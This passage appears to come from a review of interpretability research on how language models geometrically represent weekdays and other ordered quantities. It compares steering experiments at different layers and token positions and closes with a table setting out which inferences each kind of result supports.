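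They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 changes the layer 28 activation. Earlier work suggests that natural activations tend to lie where sensitivity is low. On the ring, sensitivity was lowest at the points for the seven days, and the low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

The size of this effect depends on the direction of the change. For small movements around the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days, Mistral-7B was 6.7 times as sensitive, and GPT-2 XL was 1.3 times as sensitive. When Gupta and colleagues combined all directions, the differences were only 12, 30 and 1 percent. They caution that researchers don't yet know what causes low sensitivity or whether it reliably marks natural activations.

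Three further experiments looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day towards its neighbour. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.
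- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, along one day's spoke, instead of around the ring to a point between the days.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered. The researchers then replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that a context causes for every day alike, and it left seven separate clusters.

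In the time-of-day experiment, moving the activation up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction that distinguishes late from early times, but doesn't run along the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

Clustering of activations from ordinary text is weaker evidence against a continuous curve. Each excerpt ends in exactly one weekday, so we would expect seven clusters unless something else in the text spread the activations between them. Activations for whole-number ages could also cluster at each age, even if the model represented age as continuous.

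These results appear to conflict with the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found for weekdays in the same model, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer steered | 28 | 2 |
| Token steered | last token before the answer | the weekday |
| Prompt | arithmetic question | ordinary sentence |
| Probability that the next token is a weekday | 0.739 | 0.021 |
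| Change in output around the ring | smooth | in steps |

Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday at layer 2 again produced a stepwise change, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth one. The wording of the prompt therefore doesn't explain the difference.

The effect of the layer is hard to separate from the effect of the token position. Steering at the weekday token, which changes the day that the question mentions, stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the answer position, which changes the day that the model is about to give as its answer, had no effect before layer 18.

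The number of remaining layers probably explains much of the difference in smoothness. Near the output, the model converts activations to token scores almost directly, so a gradual blend of Monday and Tuesday gradually moves probability from one to the other. This would happen even if the two days were separate groups with nothing meaningful between them. A blend made after layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can push it towards one day or the other.

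Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to dates, ages or temperatures. A researcher could test this directly with ages by fitting the curve without the average for age 35, steering to the place where 35 should be, and checking whether the model outputs 35 or a mixture of 34 and 36. An output of 35 would be evidence that the curve also represents ages between its fitted points.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied how MolmoBot, a robot-control model, represents the angle of a robot's wrist, which varies continuously. As the researchers turned the wrist through its full range in simulation, the activations traced an open arc. The intermediate points on this arc correspond to real wrist positions.

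For each degree that the researchers added to the angle, the model commanded a turn of about a third of a degree in the opposite direction. Their explanation is that the activation represents where the wrist is, not where it should go, so the model commands a turn that corrects the apparent error. The same arc could have produced a turn in either direction, depending on how the later layers use it.

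### What each outcome licenses

The table lists the inference that each result supports, along with other explanations that a researcher should check.

| Result | Supported inference | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chord and curve give the same outputs | This output doesn't need the bend | The two routes are too close together |
| The chord causes jumps and the curve does not | Later layers use more than one direction | The two methods replaced different parts of the activation |
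| Swapping one direction changes the answer as predicted | That direction is sufficient for this task | Training found a shortcut, or the output is too coarse to show a partial effect |
| Swapping one direction has no effect | The model doesn't rely on that direction alone | The swap came at the wrong layer or token |
| Outputs change in steps along the curve | The model treats the values as separate states | The quantity takes only a few values |

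Each of these inferences applies to only one task. The swaps in Qwen show that a single direction can determine the model's answer about which of two numbers is larger, but adding the same numbers could depend on a different part of the encoding. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to ordered quantities that don't wrap around.

The choice of layer matters just as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the day mentioned in a question behaves like one of seven separate states at layer 2. At layer 18 the model represents the answer as an ordinary sum, and by layer 28 it represents that sum as a position on a circle of days. A researcher who intervened at only one of these layers could draw any of three conclusions about how the model handles weekdays, depending on the layer.

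Whether chord steering can reveal a bend depends on the range of values tested. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent personas, found that the chord and the curve nearly coincide where the encoding is locally flat. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that moving along one direction in an image generator generally can't cover the full range of an ordered visual concept, although a straight line approximates part of that range well. If chord and curve steering give the same result, the researcher should therefore report how far apart the two routes were relative to the distance between neighbouring values.
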